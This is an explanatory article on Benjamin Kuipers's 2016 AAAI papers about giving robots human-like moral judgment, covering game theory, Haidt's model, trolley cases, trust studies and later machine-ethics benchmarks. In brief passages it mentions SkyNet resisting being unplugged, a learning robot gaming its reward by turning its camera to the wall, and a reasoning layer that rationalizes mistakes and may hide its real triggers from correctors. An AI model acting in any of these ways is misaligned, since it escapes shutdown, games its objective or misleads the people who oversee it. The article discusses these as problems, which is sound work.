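# Benjamin Kuipers's 2016 AAAI papers on human-like morality and ethics for robots

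## The two papers and why they say robots need morality

In early 2016 the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers, then a professor of computer science and engineering at the University of Michigan, published two papers that make versions of the same argument. He held that robots that act among people will need moral knowledge, and that this knowledge should be structured roughly as it is in humans, with fast intuitions, slower reasoning that justifies them, and still slower influence from other people. The papers belong to machine ethics, the field that studies how machines themselves, rather than their developers, might behave ethically. Kuipers sketches a design but reports no experiments and no working robot.

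Kuipers wrote the first version, *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* (2016), for a workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the workshop's papers, and Kuipers was one of the seven editors. He revised the paper as *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots* (2016) for an AAAI symposium on ethical and moral considerations in non-human agents, held at Stanford University on 21–23 March, according to the *Reports of the AAAI 2016 Spring Symposium Series*. Much of the wording is the same. Kuipers calls both versions "an evolving discussion document", so differences between them may reflect a change in his views or just redrafting.

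Kuipers came to ethics from another part of AI. In a later essay, *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), he describes training in pure mathematics and spending his career on commonsense knowledge, the ordinary grasp of space, objects, change and action that an agent needs to make sense of its surroundings. He treats ethics as another domain of commonsense knowledge. In his slides for a 2016 talk, *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, he lists morality, ethics and trust alongside understanding other people's beliefs and goals. He therefore asks, from a designer's point of view, what a robot would have to know to behave well and what that knowledge is good for.

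### The argument in five steps

1. Robots such as self-driving cars may come to act as members of society.
2. AI textbooks tell an agent to maximize its expected utility, which in practice usually means its own reward.
3. Agents that each maximize their own reward can all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.
4. Moral rules, like other social norms, steer agents away from those outcomes and towards better ones.
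5. So robots that act among people need moral rules.

Kuipers uses "members of society" in a limited sense that doesn't imply rights or standing. Both 2016 papers restrict the point to robots that act as agents in their own right, not tools under human control, and his 2022 essay defines a society as a collection of agents that share an environment and interact. A self-driving car on a public road qualifies. As he explains in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (2018), people give the car its goals and planning algorithms, but the algorithms generate subgoals as the situation demands, and in that sense the car makes its own decisions.

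The textbook is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell was also a fellow editor of the workshop volume). It defines rational choice by a formula. A utility function U assigns a number to every state of the world, higher for states the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action a, given evidence e, is then

EU(a | e) = Σ P(Result(a) = s′ | a, e) × U(s′),

where the sum runs over every state s′ that the action might produce. The agent works this out for each available action and takes the one with the highest total. Nothing in the formula settles whose interests U measures. Kuipers's complaint is about what AI researchers usually put there, namely the agent's own expected reward.

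### Two prisoners and a shared pasture

The 2016 papers cite well-known games to support the claim that such agents can all lose, but don't work through them. The 2018 article gives payoffs for the best known, the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police have separated you and your partner in crime. Each of you can cooperate with the other by refusing to testify, or defect by testifying. The payoffs are years in jail, written as negative numbers, with yours first.

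| | Partner refuses | Partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **You refuse** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **You testify** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

If your partner refuses to testify, testifying gets you no jail time instead of one year. If your partner testifies, testifying gets you three years instead of four. Testifying is better either way, and your partner faces the same choice, so two utility maximizers both testify and serve three years each. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is also the worst result for the pair, who serve six years in total instead of the two they would have served if both had refused. Kuipers calls such traps bad "local optima", a term from optimization.

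The same problem arises in larger groups. In the Public Goods Game, players pay into a pool that the organizer multiplies and divides equally. With four players and a pool that doubles, a player gets back only fifty cents of each dollar they invest, so a selfish player invests nothing, whatever the others do. If all four do this, they miss the chance to double their money. In the Tragedy of the Commons, herders share a pasture. Each herder gains from grazing one more animal, but everyone bears the damage, and together they ruin the grass. In the workshop paper, Kuipers proposes grazing limits for the herders and the rule "Don't rat on your partner!" for the prisoners. The symposium paper omits both.

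Both papers open with two disasters that differ from these games. A factory converts the Earth into paperclips, and SkyNet, the computer in *Terminator 2*, starts a nuclear war to stop people unplugging it. In each disaster a single machine does the damage by pursuing one goal without limit, whereas in the games several ordinary decision-makers make choices that leave them all worse off. A rule that gets the prisoners to cooperate would not obviously restrain the paperclip factory, which has little to gain from anyone's cooperation. The argument from the games applies much more directly to robots in traffic.

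### Driving on the right

Kuipers takes his illustration from traffic to avoid "hot-button" issues. If everyone could drive anywhere on the road, drivers would have to go slowly and carefully because anybody might be coming at them. Once all drivers agree to keep to the right, travel becomes safer and faster for everyone. The same principle, he writes, applies to rules against killing, stealing and lying, and to norms against littering or cutting in line. Without them, people use their resources to protect themselves or clean up after others.

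The saving is real, but choosing which side of the road to drive on is a coordination problem rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two oncoming drivers each score 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 if they choose differently. Both keeping right is then an equilibrium, and so is both keeping left. Once the others keep right, even a perfectly selfish driver does too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a prisoner who is sure that his partner will stay silent still saves a year by testifying. The driving example therefore shows that a shared rule can be very valuable, but not that utility maximizers would break it, which Kuipers needs to show if they are to require morality as well. Theft and littering would have been better examples, even if they are hot-button issues, because a selfish person does gain by breaking those rules. A litterer, for instance, still enjoys the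 street that everyone else keeps clean.

Kuipers makes the same mistake when he summarizes what morality is for as "converging on far better equilibrium states". That fits the road example but not the prisoners' mutual silence, which is not an equilibrium because either player can disrupt it unilaterally, as Kuipers himself says in 2018. To make it one, something has to change the payoffs, such as the sanctions from a prisoner's other associates that both 2016 papers mention. The workshop paper also contains a stronger traffic example, the four-way stop, where a newly arrived driver must let every car already there go first. Pushing in would save that driver time but delay the others, so this rule does restrain self-interest. The symposium paper omits this example.

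### Whose utility?

Changing the utility function U can remove the dilemma. If each prisoner counts both prison sentences equally, mutual silence scores −2 for each of them, a split −4, and mutual testimony −6. Staying silent then scores 2 points higher than testifying, whatever the other prisoner does, so two utility maximizers cooperate without a moral rule to guide them. The bad outcome in the original game came from the selfishness of the utility function rather than from maximization itself.

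Kuipers grants in both 2016 papers that utility can "in principle" cover the welfare of everyone in society, but he writes that this is far harder to do and that people in AI and robotics seldom seriously propose it. His case against utility maximization therefore rests on a practical claim. The 2018 article gives some support for that claim from medical decision analysis, which involves steps that a car with one second to brake could not carry out. Before an analyst can calculate anything for a patient, somebody has to list the possible outcomes, search the literature for probabilities and interview the patient at length about how good or bad each outcome would be. Afterwards the analyst still has to check how much errors in the estimates could change the answer.

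Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, raises a separate difficulty in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*. Even if designers write moral values into a robot's utility function, the function must still weigh them against ordinary factors such as energy use. The robot might then carry a severely wounded person to hospital or merely call for help and wait, depending on how much energy each option would use. Intuitively, energy use should not decide this. To prevent that, the weight on energy would have to shrink as the moral stakes rise, but the added values were already supposed to account for those stakes.

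These are good reasons not to have a robot compute everyone's welfare on the spot. They are weaker reasons against welfare calculations in general, because somebody still has to judge whether a given rule leaves people better off. Kuipers lists this problem among his open questions, though designers and societies, unlike a car, can take years to work on it. In 2018 he also asks whether anyone can formulate a utility measure that is sensitive to trust and long-term cooperation but still fast enough to compute in real time. Such a measure would remove much of the need for separate moral rules. By 2022 he blames badly simplified models and accepts that utility maximization with an appropriate measure can be a valuable tool.

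### Safe robots or moral ones

Other critics doubt that robots need morality of any kind. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, address machine ethicists in general. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that does its own moral reasoning, without human input at the time, and goes beyond questions of safety. They see no good reason to build one, because engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features, such as guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors, or by limiting where people use them. They argue that working in a morally serious setting doesn't mean a machine needs moral reasoning. Nobody asks a therapy dog in a care home to reason ethically, and Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, leaves the decision to the human operator. They would call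 such machines "safe robots" and put a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. They also cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who wants people to design robots deliberately as instruments, not moral agents. Bryson had a paper at the same Stanford symposium as Kuipers, according to AAAI's list for *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents* (2016).

Scheutz, one of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's main targets, thinks that safety features are not enough because designers cannot foresee every situation. For example, a cat sitting on a robot vacuum cleaner might leap off when it starts and sprain an ankle, which no built-in precaution covered. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that by this reasoning every phone and kettle would need morality. Formosa and Ryan take a middle position in *Making Moral Machines*. They agree that a toaster only has to be safe,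 but argue that safety gives no guidance when doing nothing would let someone come to harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, or when safety conflicts with a different value, as when a patient refuses medicine. If there is also no time to hand the decision to a human, as in emergency braking, they think the machine has to make a moral choice.

Eight machine ethicists and commentators answered the critique in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, but they did not all agree. Fabio Fossa argues that human driving calls for moral agency, so society can ban autonomous cars, build them to ignore the moral side of driving, or build them to take it into account. He prefers the last option. Alan Winfield sides partly with the critics. He writes that machines that reason explicitly from ethical principles are not inevitable, and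 that only a few laboratory prototypes existed at the time. He is sceptical about putting such machines into the real world at all.

Kuipers has an answer to part of this. He wrote in 2018 that, for robots, following social norms "does not require them to be true moral agents" who can genuinely take responsibility for what they do. His popular article for Robohub, *Beyond Asimov*, likewise says that only competent adult humans can take full responsibility, yet we expect children, animals and corporations to behave as well as they can, and may expect the same of robots. This deals with the worry about responsibility, but the robot he proposes still falls under van Wynsberghe and Robbins's definition. That definition is based on moral reasoning, and his robot would reason about its judgments and justify them to others.

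The keep-right rule doesn't help Kuipers here, because an engineer can program it in. The five steps show at most that robots should comply with moral rules. A robot may also need to represent those rules, recognize when they apply and explain itself, depending on how varied and unforeseeable its situations are. Formosa and Ryan's cases give some reason to think that certain robots do need to.

### Two conclusions

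The two papers also reach different conclusions. In the workshop paper, Kuipers concludes that moral constraints should set the boundaries within which a robot may maximize its own utility. In the symposium paper, he concludes that robots should follow such constraints "rather than determining their behavioral choices according to individual utility maximization". Under the workshop paper's view, a robot taxi rules out speeding and driving on the left, then takes the most profitable remaining route. If the symposium paper is read literally, the taxi could not consider profit, and it is unclear how it would choose among the many routes that traffic law permits.

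The difference disappears for the prisoners, because once testifying is forbidden, silence is their only option and there is nothing to maximize. It matters whenever the rules permit more than one action, which is nearly always. Kuipers does not explain the change, and he may not have meant the stronger reading, because the symposium paper still says that moral constraints leave "plenty of room for individual choice and reward maximization". The workshop version is easier to defend, but it has a gap too, which Scheutz shows by building up such a robot rule by rule. The robot discards every impermissible action and then picks the remaining one with the highest utility. When all its options are impermissible, including doing nothing, it has none left to choose from. If it then falls back on utility, it takes whichever action is best from its own perspective, which may not be the one that does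 the least harm.

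## Fast reactions, slower justification and social influence

A robot with a rule against hurting people still has to detect when somebody is getting hurt, and it may have only a moment to do so. To design a robot that can do this, Kuipers borrowed from psychologists who study moral judgment, chiefly Joshua Greene and Jonathan Haidt. Both think that a fast, automatic reaction comes first and slower reasoning follows, but they disagree about what the reasoning does.

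### Greene and Haidt

In 2001 Greene and his colleagues used functional MRI to scan people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. Kuipers summarizes the result as quick activity in areas related to emotion, followed by slower activity in areas related to deliberation. Functional MRI tracks blood flow, which lags seconds behind the brain's activity, so it is better at separating the two processes than at timing them. Greene later proposed a dual-process theory, in which the slow process works out the consequences of each option for everyone affected and can reach an answer that conflicts with the emotional one. For example, someone who recoils at breaking a promise might still break it after adding up who gains and who loses.

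In Haidt's account, the social intuitionist model, that rarely happens. People have an intuition about a situation and judge accordingly, and their reasoning then builds a case to put to others. Haidt's diagram shows two people, A and B, and six links:

1. A's intuition produces A's judgment.
2. A's judgment prompts A to find reasons for it after the fact.
3. A's reasons influence B's intuitions.
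4. A's judgment influences B's intuitions by example, without any reasons.
5. A's reasoning changes A's own judgment.
6. A's reasoning changes A's own intuitions.

Haidt thinks people rarely override their first intuition by reasoning (link 5 in his model) or reach a new one through private reflection (link 6). Because people influence each other's judgments, they mostly correct one another rather than themselves, and communities tend to converge on shared judgments.

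Kuipers sides with Haidt. He reproduces the diagram in both 2016 papers and proposes a robot with four parts:

- quick rules, drawn from several "moral foundations", that trigger a reaction
- slower reasoning that explains and justifies the reaction
- signals that show other agents what kind of partner the robot is, an idea from the legal scholar Eric Posner
- social influence, over years or longer, through each agent's example and reasons

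Kuipers illustrates the slowest process with slavery, which societies accepted for millennia before largely agreeing that it is wrong. The conclusions a society reaches this way must then be built into the robot's quick rules, or the robot will keep reacting as before. Kuipers writes that the results are "compiled" into those rules, as a programmer compiles code into a form that runs fast, but he doesn't describe how this would work.

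### Six foundations and a pattern for harm

The content of the quick rules comes from Haidt's six moral foundations, which are dimensions of intuitive moral response. *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes them roughly as follows.

| Foundation | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Care / harm | Kindness and nurturance, based on empathy and attachment |
| Fairness / cheating | Justice, rights and returning favours |
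| Loyalty / betrayal | Standing by one's group, even at a cost |
| Authority / subversion | Respect for leaders, rank and tradition |
| Sanctity / degradation | Purity, self-discipline and avoiding contamination |
| Liberty / oppression | Resistance to domination |

Haidt holds that each moral foundation evolved to meet a recurring challenge. The care/harm foundation first made parents respond quickly to their own child's distress, and the same reaction now extends to other people's children and cute animals.

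In Kuipers's robot, the foundations are pattern-directed rules, which fire at once when the current situation matches a stored pattern. To match anything, the robot needs a description of events in symbols instead of pixels. The workshop paper offers one for harm, which the symposium paper omits:

- Patient: A
- Condition: from happy or satisfied to sad or needy
- Agent: B

The agent causes the event, and the patient is whoever it happens to. Kuipers also gives a version that stores the "before" and "after" as two separate episodes.

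This pattern, in which an agent turns a happy patient into a sad one, is too broad. It fits a nurse who vaccinates a toddler and a chess player who beats an opponent. But it misses a pickpocket whose victim hasn't noticed the theft yet. Kuipers knows that moral judgments can depend on intentions, and lists recognizing them among his unsolved problems, but the pattern includes neither the agent's intention nor whether the patient consented.

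The workshop paper also suggests how the robot could learn to respond to harm. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns a policy, or way of choosing actions, that brings more reward. Kuipers proposes that the degree of match to a foundation could serve as the reward until the robot has learned a suitable response. He gives no formula, but if matches ran from 0 to 1 and harm counted as negative, a scene that matched harm at 0.8 would give a reward of −0.8. If the robot then called a teacher and the match fell to 0.1, the reward would rise to −0.1, making the robot more likely to call a teacher next time.

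The robot could also raise its reward by turning its camera to the wall. To prevent this, a designer would have to reward changes in the world and not just in what the robot sees, which is much harder. Kuipers doesn't explain how to combine the six rewards, which will sometimes conflict, as when a child disobeys a teacher to protect a friend. A robot that learns this way still maximizes expected reward, which he criticizes in AI textbooks, but its reward depends on what happens to other people. Similarly, the prisoners' dilemma disappears once each prisoner cares about both sentences.

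The symposium paper drops this explanation, although Kuipers still writes in its conclusion that the reactions can drive reinforcement learning.

### A boy loses his lunch money

A picture in the workshop paper seems to show an older boy bullying a younger one and stealing his lunch money. Kuipers uses it only to discuss recognition, but it can also illustrate his whole design if we imagine a robot helping to supervise the playground.

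The robot first has to see that the two boys are part of one event and read their positions, expressions and behaviour. It then fills in the pattern, with the younger boy as the patient, his mood as the condition that has changed, and the older boy as the agent. The close match activates care/harm, and the transfer of money may also activate fairness/cheating. If the robot has already learned a response, such as going over and calling a teacher, it acts immediately.

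When the teacher arrives, the robot explains that the older boy took some money and that the younger one was upset. This explanation is an example of Haidt's second link, because the robot reached its judgment before it assembled its reasons. By intervening in front of everybody, the robot also signalled what it won't ignore.

The teacher might reply that the boys are brothers, and that the younger one had taken the money from the older one's bag that morning. If the social layer works, the robot reacts a little differently to the next similar scene. Its report may also lead the teacher to watch the brothers more closely. Over the years, the school's view of what counts as bullying may change too. In the symposium paper, Kuipers replaces the boys with three laughing girls who have isolated a fourth. Nobody in that picture is violent or takes anything, and a school might once have considered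 it outside its responsibility.

### The forecast for 2026

Kuipers didn't think that anyone could build this robot in 2016. Besides the problem of judging whether a rule leaves people better off, he asked how a robot could

- infer people's intentions, perhaps through inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to goals
- decide which features of a situation matter
- give explanations and learn from other people's
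- acquire the foundations in the first place, and why there should be these six and not others.

Kuipers wrote that computer vision could not yet recognize the moral content of images, though software could already detect how people were standing and grouped. He thought researchers could combine this with predictions of actions' consequences and better reading of faces and bodies, and he expected "significant progress within the next decade".

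That decade is now over, and Kuipers was largely right. The progress came mostly from vision-language models, which are general-purpose systems that take in pictures and text together, rather than from the separate components he had listed.

Yan and colleagues ran the closest test of his forecast, since theirs uses Haidt's six foundations. They started with 116 short descriptions of moral violations that psychologists had written for studies of people. A language model rewrote each one with ten different sets of characters and places, an image generator drew the resulting 1,160 scenes, and the researchers gave the main character a line in a speech bubble. Models then judged whether the behaviour was wrong, named the foundation it violated, and chose what the character should say. In a later revision of the study, OpenAI's GPT-5 did best of the 27 models.

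| Task | GPT-5 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | 77.0% | 50.0% |
| Which foundation? | 68.1% | 14.3% |
| What should the character say? | 86.2% | 50.0% |

GPT-5 scored 90.8% on fairness and 82.7% on care, but only 63.6% on sanctity. These results are well above chance, but they depend heavily on the text in the speech bubbles. For the first task, the researchers made an innocent version of each picture by changing only the words in the bubble. When they replaced the pictures with written descriptions, GPT-5's overall score fell only from 77.1% to 72.8%. Kuipers's playground example has no captions to rely on. *MoralCLIP* (2025), which trains a model to represent moral foundations in images and text, describes earlier work on images as limited in scope and depth.

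Researchers have tested judgments about physical danger more thoroughly. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's first ASIMOV benchmark. The researchers took ordinary video frames from homes and offices and had an image model add hazards, such as a chainsaw on a table. They then asked whether a given instruction was undesirable. The answer can depend on the robot's job, since a demolition robot may have good reason to pick up the chainsaw and a robot butler does not. The best setup agreed with human judgments 84.3% of the time across the benchmark, which also includes text-only questions. That setup used a "constitution", a list of rules that a model had generated from examples.

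The second version, presented by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, has 319 written scenarios and 287 short generated videos based on hospital injury reports. Three leading models of the time picked the most likely type of injury from four options in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. They did worse on video, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, 40% for GPT-5 and much less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Predicting the consequences of actions, one of the abilities Kuipers had asked for, was harder even in text. The top models scored 74% when asked whether an action would make an injury more or less likely.

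Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are already controlling robots. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that Google's model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and restarts it once the area is clear. However, Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare or transport. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), researchers gave six frontier models control of a pair of robot arms, along with harmful instructions. Four of the six refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. This tests moral restraint, but the instruction states the harmful act, so the model doesn't have to recognize it from the scene.

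Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 1,632 test tasks for *EmbodiSafety* because they think yes-or-no questions about rules don't show whether a model understands a hazard. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers still lack tests of whether a real robot can respond in time from start to finish. Machines can now recognize many of the physical harms Kuipers had in mind, but none of these tests has a robot watch a group of silent children and work out whether they are bullying one of them.

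### Should robots judge the way people do?

Even if a robot could do all this, it wouldn't follow that it should. Kuipers moves quickly from describing the structure of human moral judgment to treating that structure as good, and the first doesn't establish the second. In both 2016 papers, he writes that this structure "suggests" what an adequate design for robots should include.

Kuipers's better argument for combining fast rules with slower reasoning doesn't depend on psychology. A car that has to brake has no time to deliberate, but the world is too complicated for quick rules to be right every time. He makes this explicit in 2018, when he lists speed, complexity and the need to learn as requirements for any design. Results from Jindal and colleagues suggest that machines also face a trade-off between speed and accuracy, even though they are not products of evolution. The small, fast models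 that a robot would need for constant monitoring generally did worse than the large ones, and every model followed physical constraints better when it had more time to reason.

The six foundations have no such support. A parent's quick response to a crying child is worth copying, but a preference for one's own group may not be. Kuipers warned in 2022 that people tend to trust those who share their customs, and that this encourages discrimination and racism against everyone else. A robot with a human sense of loyalty could pick up the same habit. To be easy to live with, a robot mainly needs to understand people's reactions rather than share them, though Kuipers might argue that sharing them would help. For example, a care robot should recognize what a patient would find degrading, even if it has no rule of its own about purity.

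### Disputes over the psychology

The list of foundations has also changed. Haidt and his collaborators began with five and later added liberty. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality and left liberty out of their new questionnaire, so their six foundations differ from the six that Kuipers used.

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has a rival theory, "morality as cooperation", which derives seven parts of morality from seven problems of living together: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property rights. Curry and his colleagues checked the theory against anthropologists' records of 60 societies. They found that the predicted behaviours almost always appeared in the records and were always described as good. Kuipers discusses the theory in his 2022 essay, which no longer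 includes Haidt's list. He doesn't accept all of the theory, and cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan's objection that some moralities do more than solve problems of cooperation.

The choice of list would affect what the playground robot learns. Under Haidt's scheme, the stolen lunch money is mainly a case of harm, while under Curry's it looks more like a violation of property rights. A robot trained on either list would step in, but one that classified the scene as a property violation might then ignore the three girls, who haven't taken anything. The dispute also affects test scores, because models in the study by Yan and colleagues get credit for naming the foundation that Haidt's theory assigns to a scene. Some answers scored as errors may therefore reasonably differ from the theory.

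Bago and De Neys challenged Greene's theory in *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019). They gave people dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Participants first answered under time pressure while holding something else in memory, then had time to reconsider. If Greene is right, people who choose to save the larger number should usually have to override a first reaction. Instead, most of those who ended up with that answer had given it the first time. This is much less of a problem for Kuipers, whose robot needs quick reactions that already take other people's welfare into account. The results suggest that people often have such reactions.

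### A robot that defends its mistakes

Haidt's model creates a different problem for Kuipers, because if the robot reasons to justify its reactions, it may become good at defending its mistakes. The workshop paper includes "rationalize" among the jobs of the reasoning layer, a word Kuipers removes from the symposium version. Suppose the playground robot wrongly accuses the older brother. It can still defend the accusation by truthfully pointing out that he is bigger, that he took the money and that the younger boy was upset.

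In Haidt's model, other people can correct a person's moral judgments because they have different intuitions and will argue back. Robots may not provide that variety. Kuipers suggests in 2018 that one robot's moral expertise could be copied into others. A thousand copies of the playground robot would all agree about the brothers, so humans would have to correct them. To do that, they would need to know what actually triggered the robots' reaction, which a plausible explanation made up afterwards might hide.

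By 2018 Kuipers had changed the design. The slower process is now used "to confirm or revise" the quick rules, and he adds that just having to explain a bad decision gives an agent the chance to learn from it. In Haidt's terms, the robot would regularly use links 5 and 6, which people seldom use. This is a clear improvement, since there is no reason to build a human weakness into a machine.

However, more reasoning doesn't always produce better judgments. Yan and colleagues compared three models with versions that reason at length before answering. With reasoning, one model's score rose from 56.4% to 62.2%, another's barely changed and the third's fell slightly. In one picture, a man on a train says that he will take the seat next to a woman. The ordinary model judged this acceptable, which was the expected answer. The reasoning version went back and forth about what the man might be implying,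 then judged his remark wrong. It had no way to check its interpretation, whereas a robot that reviews its decisions afterwards can at least look at what happened next.

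## What the ethical theories contribute, tested on trolley cases

A robot that reviews its own decisions needs a standard for judging them. Kuipers looked for this standard in two theories that philosophers usually treat as rivals. Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone's equally. Deontology holds that people have duties, such as not to kill or lie, that can apply even when breaking them would do more good.

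### Welfare as the purpose, rules as the method

In both 2016 papers, Kuipers describes the purpose of morality in utilitarian terms, as improving the welfare of everyone in society. But a robot that has to act at once can't calculate how its actions would affect everyone's welfare, so it relies on its pattern-directed rules, which he calls deontological.

In the symposium paper, Kuipers calls the result "a kind of rule utilitarianism". A rule utilitarian judges an action by whether it follows the right rules, and picks the rules that do the most good overall. On this view, stealing is wrong because everyone is worse off when people can't depend on keeping their property. A particular theft is therefore wrong even if the thief needs the money more than the owner does.

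Kuipers's design takes less from deontology than it seems to. Any rule can be quick to apply, including one that a utilitarian chose. Deontologists differ in their reason for the rules, since many of them hold that nobody may override a person's rights for the benefit of others. Kuipers keeps the rules without that reason. His design also has a gap, because a rule utilitarian selects rules for their effects on welfare, but the robot's first rules come from Haidt's moral foundations, which nobody selected that way.

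Rule utilitarianism suits robots better than people in one respect. A person's decision to break a promise usually affects only a few others, but a designer's rule for breaking promises goes into thousands of machines, so the designer's choice has the effects of everyone following the rule.

### Killing one to save five

Kuipers tests his combination on three thought experiments from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson.

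- **Switch:** A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead.
- **Footbridge:** You can save the five only by pushing a very large man off a bridge, so that his body stops the trolley.
- **Surgeon:** Five patients are about to die for lack of organs. You are preparing a healthy, sedated man for a colonoscopy, and his organs would save them all.

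Kuipers writes that most people would pull the switch, but a large majority would not push the man, and even more would refuse to sacrifice the patient, though each case trades one life for five. A deontologist can explain the refusals by saying that it is wrong to use a person as a spare part. Kuipers instead conjectures that when people say what someone "should" do, they silently take into account what will happen once others hear about it. A decision shows others what kind of decision-maker you are, and they will change their behaviour accordingly. If he is right, people who refuse are making a utilitarian judgment that includes these later effects.

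In the footbridge case, Kuipers points to two less obvious problems with pushing the man. You can't be sure that his body will stop the trolley, and even if it does, people may not trust you on footbridges again. The uncertainty can't explain much by itself. If pushing certainly kills one person and might save five, it saves lives on average whenever the chance of success is above one in five. At those odds, the loss of trust has to justify refusing.

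Kuipers doesn't explain why pulling the switch doesn't have the same drawback, but he could point out that a worker who might be on either track is safer if people divert trolleys towards the smaller group. Someone who crosses a footbridge but never works on the tracks would risk being pushed without becoming any safer.

### The surgeon's arithmetic

Kuipers finds the surgeon case "particularly instructive". If people knew that doctors might sacrifice them, many would avoid colonoscopies, and some would die of undetected cancers. He gives no figures, but suppose that colonoscopies prevent 2,000 deaths a year in some country, and that its surgeons sacrifice 100 patients a year to save 500 others, a net gain of 400 lives.

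| Patients who stay away | Net lives gained through transplants | Extra cancer deaths | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 | 400 lives gained |
| 10% | 400 | 200 | 200 lives gained |
| 20% | 400 | 400 | No difference |
| 30% | 400 | 600 | 200 lives lost |

With these numbers, Kuipers is right if more than a fifth of patients stay away, but if only a tenth do, the same reasoning would justify the killings. People who object to the killings probably wouldn't change their minds on learning that fewer patients than expected stay away.

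Suppose a surgeon can pass the death off as a reaction to the sedative, and nobody will ever find out. No patients stay away, so the surgeon kills one person and saves five. Most people would probably still call it murder, and Kuipers's conjecture no longer explains why. He could reply that people don't really believe a secret can be kept forever, because their intuitions come from a world in which secrets get out.

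Rule utilitarianism gives him a better reply. The question becomes what would happen if surgeons generally followed the rule "kill a patient when you can hide it". Patients could fear that rule without discovering any particular killing. But this reply works only if moral rules have authority of their own. In the abstract of a 2016 plenary lecture, Kuipers describes them as heuristics, practical approximations to a calculation that is too hard for any individual. A surgeon who knew all the consequences would have no reason to stick to an approximation.

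The lecture also changes what the calculation is meant to measure. The final test of a morality is now whether the society "survives and thrives", and individual welfare is secondary "in an evolutionary sense". This standard is worrying because slave-owning societies survived for millennia.

### Do people trust someone who would push?

Part of the conjecture can be tested experimentally. If moral decisions work as signals, people should trust someone less after learning that he would sacrifice one person for five. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested this with American volunteers recruited online. Participants read a partner's answer to a dilemma. Some partners said that killing is just wrong, even if it has good consequences, and others said that it is better to save five lives than one. Participants then played a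 trust game, in which they could send the partner some of a small sum. The experimenters multiplied whatever they sent, and the partner decided how much to give back.

| Dilemma | Participants | Sent to a partner who rejected the killing | Sent to a partner who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, for real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor instead of a push | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Switch | 122 | 53% | 59% |
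| Wounded soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

The difference in trust in the switch case was not statistically significant. In the trapdoor version, a switch drops the large man onto the tracks, so dislike of physical violence can't fully explain the footbridge result. In the soldier case, a wounded soldier caught in a trap begs his leader not to leave him to enemy torturers, and people put more trust in someone who would kill him. Everett and colleagues conclude that people look for partners who respect others' wishes and don't use them as mere means.

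This supports Kuipers's claim that moral decisions work as signals, but it doesn't show that people add up the effects of those signals when they make moral judgments. Everett and colleagues suggest instead that people who disliked sacrificing others may have attracted more partners over the course of evolution, so the dislike became an intuition. That would explain why the secret surgery still seems wrong, since people would have the intuition even when nobody is watching. This explanation also fits Kuipers's fast rules better than the idea that people silently calculate the effects of their signals.

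FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful replication of the study, from 2017, in its entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. A larger experiment by Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, later complicated the result. The journal approved their plan before they collected any data. They wrote 32 versions of a dilemma in which gas is leaking into a hospital room and a doctor can save several patients by venting it onto a soldier. The analysis covered 930 people, who each played eight trust games with partners whose answers they had seen.

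Trust depended most on whether the partner agreed with the participant. On a five-point scale, people who favoured the sacrifice trusted a partner who endorsed it 1.22 points more than one who rejected it, while people who opposed it trusted the endorsing partner 0.79 points less. Since most participants favoured the sacrifice, participants trusted utilitarian partners more overall. After the researchers controlled for participants' own views, it made no detectable difference to trust whether the soldier's exposure was a means of saving the patients or a side effect. That counts against the explanation that Everett and colleagues preferred. In their footbridge studies, even people who would push the man showed no consistent preference for a partner who agreed with them.

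A robot's refusal to sacrifice someone may therefore reassure one person and alarm another, because not everyone sees such a refusal as a sign of good character.

### People expect something different from robots

All these experiments concern human decision-makers. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare people's moral judgments about humans and robots. In two online experiments with 316 participants, people thought robots should sacrifice one person for the good of many more strongly than they thought humans should, and they blamed robots more than humans for failing to do so. They generally thought a human was allowed to make the sacrifice, but blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

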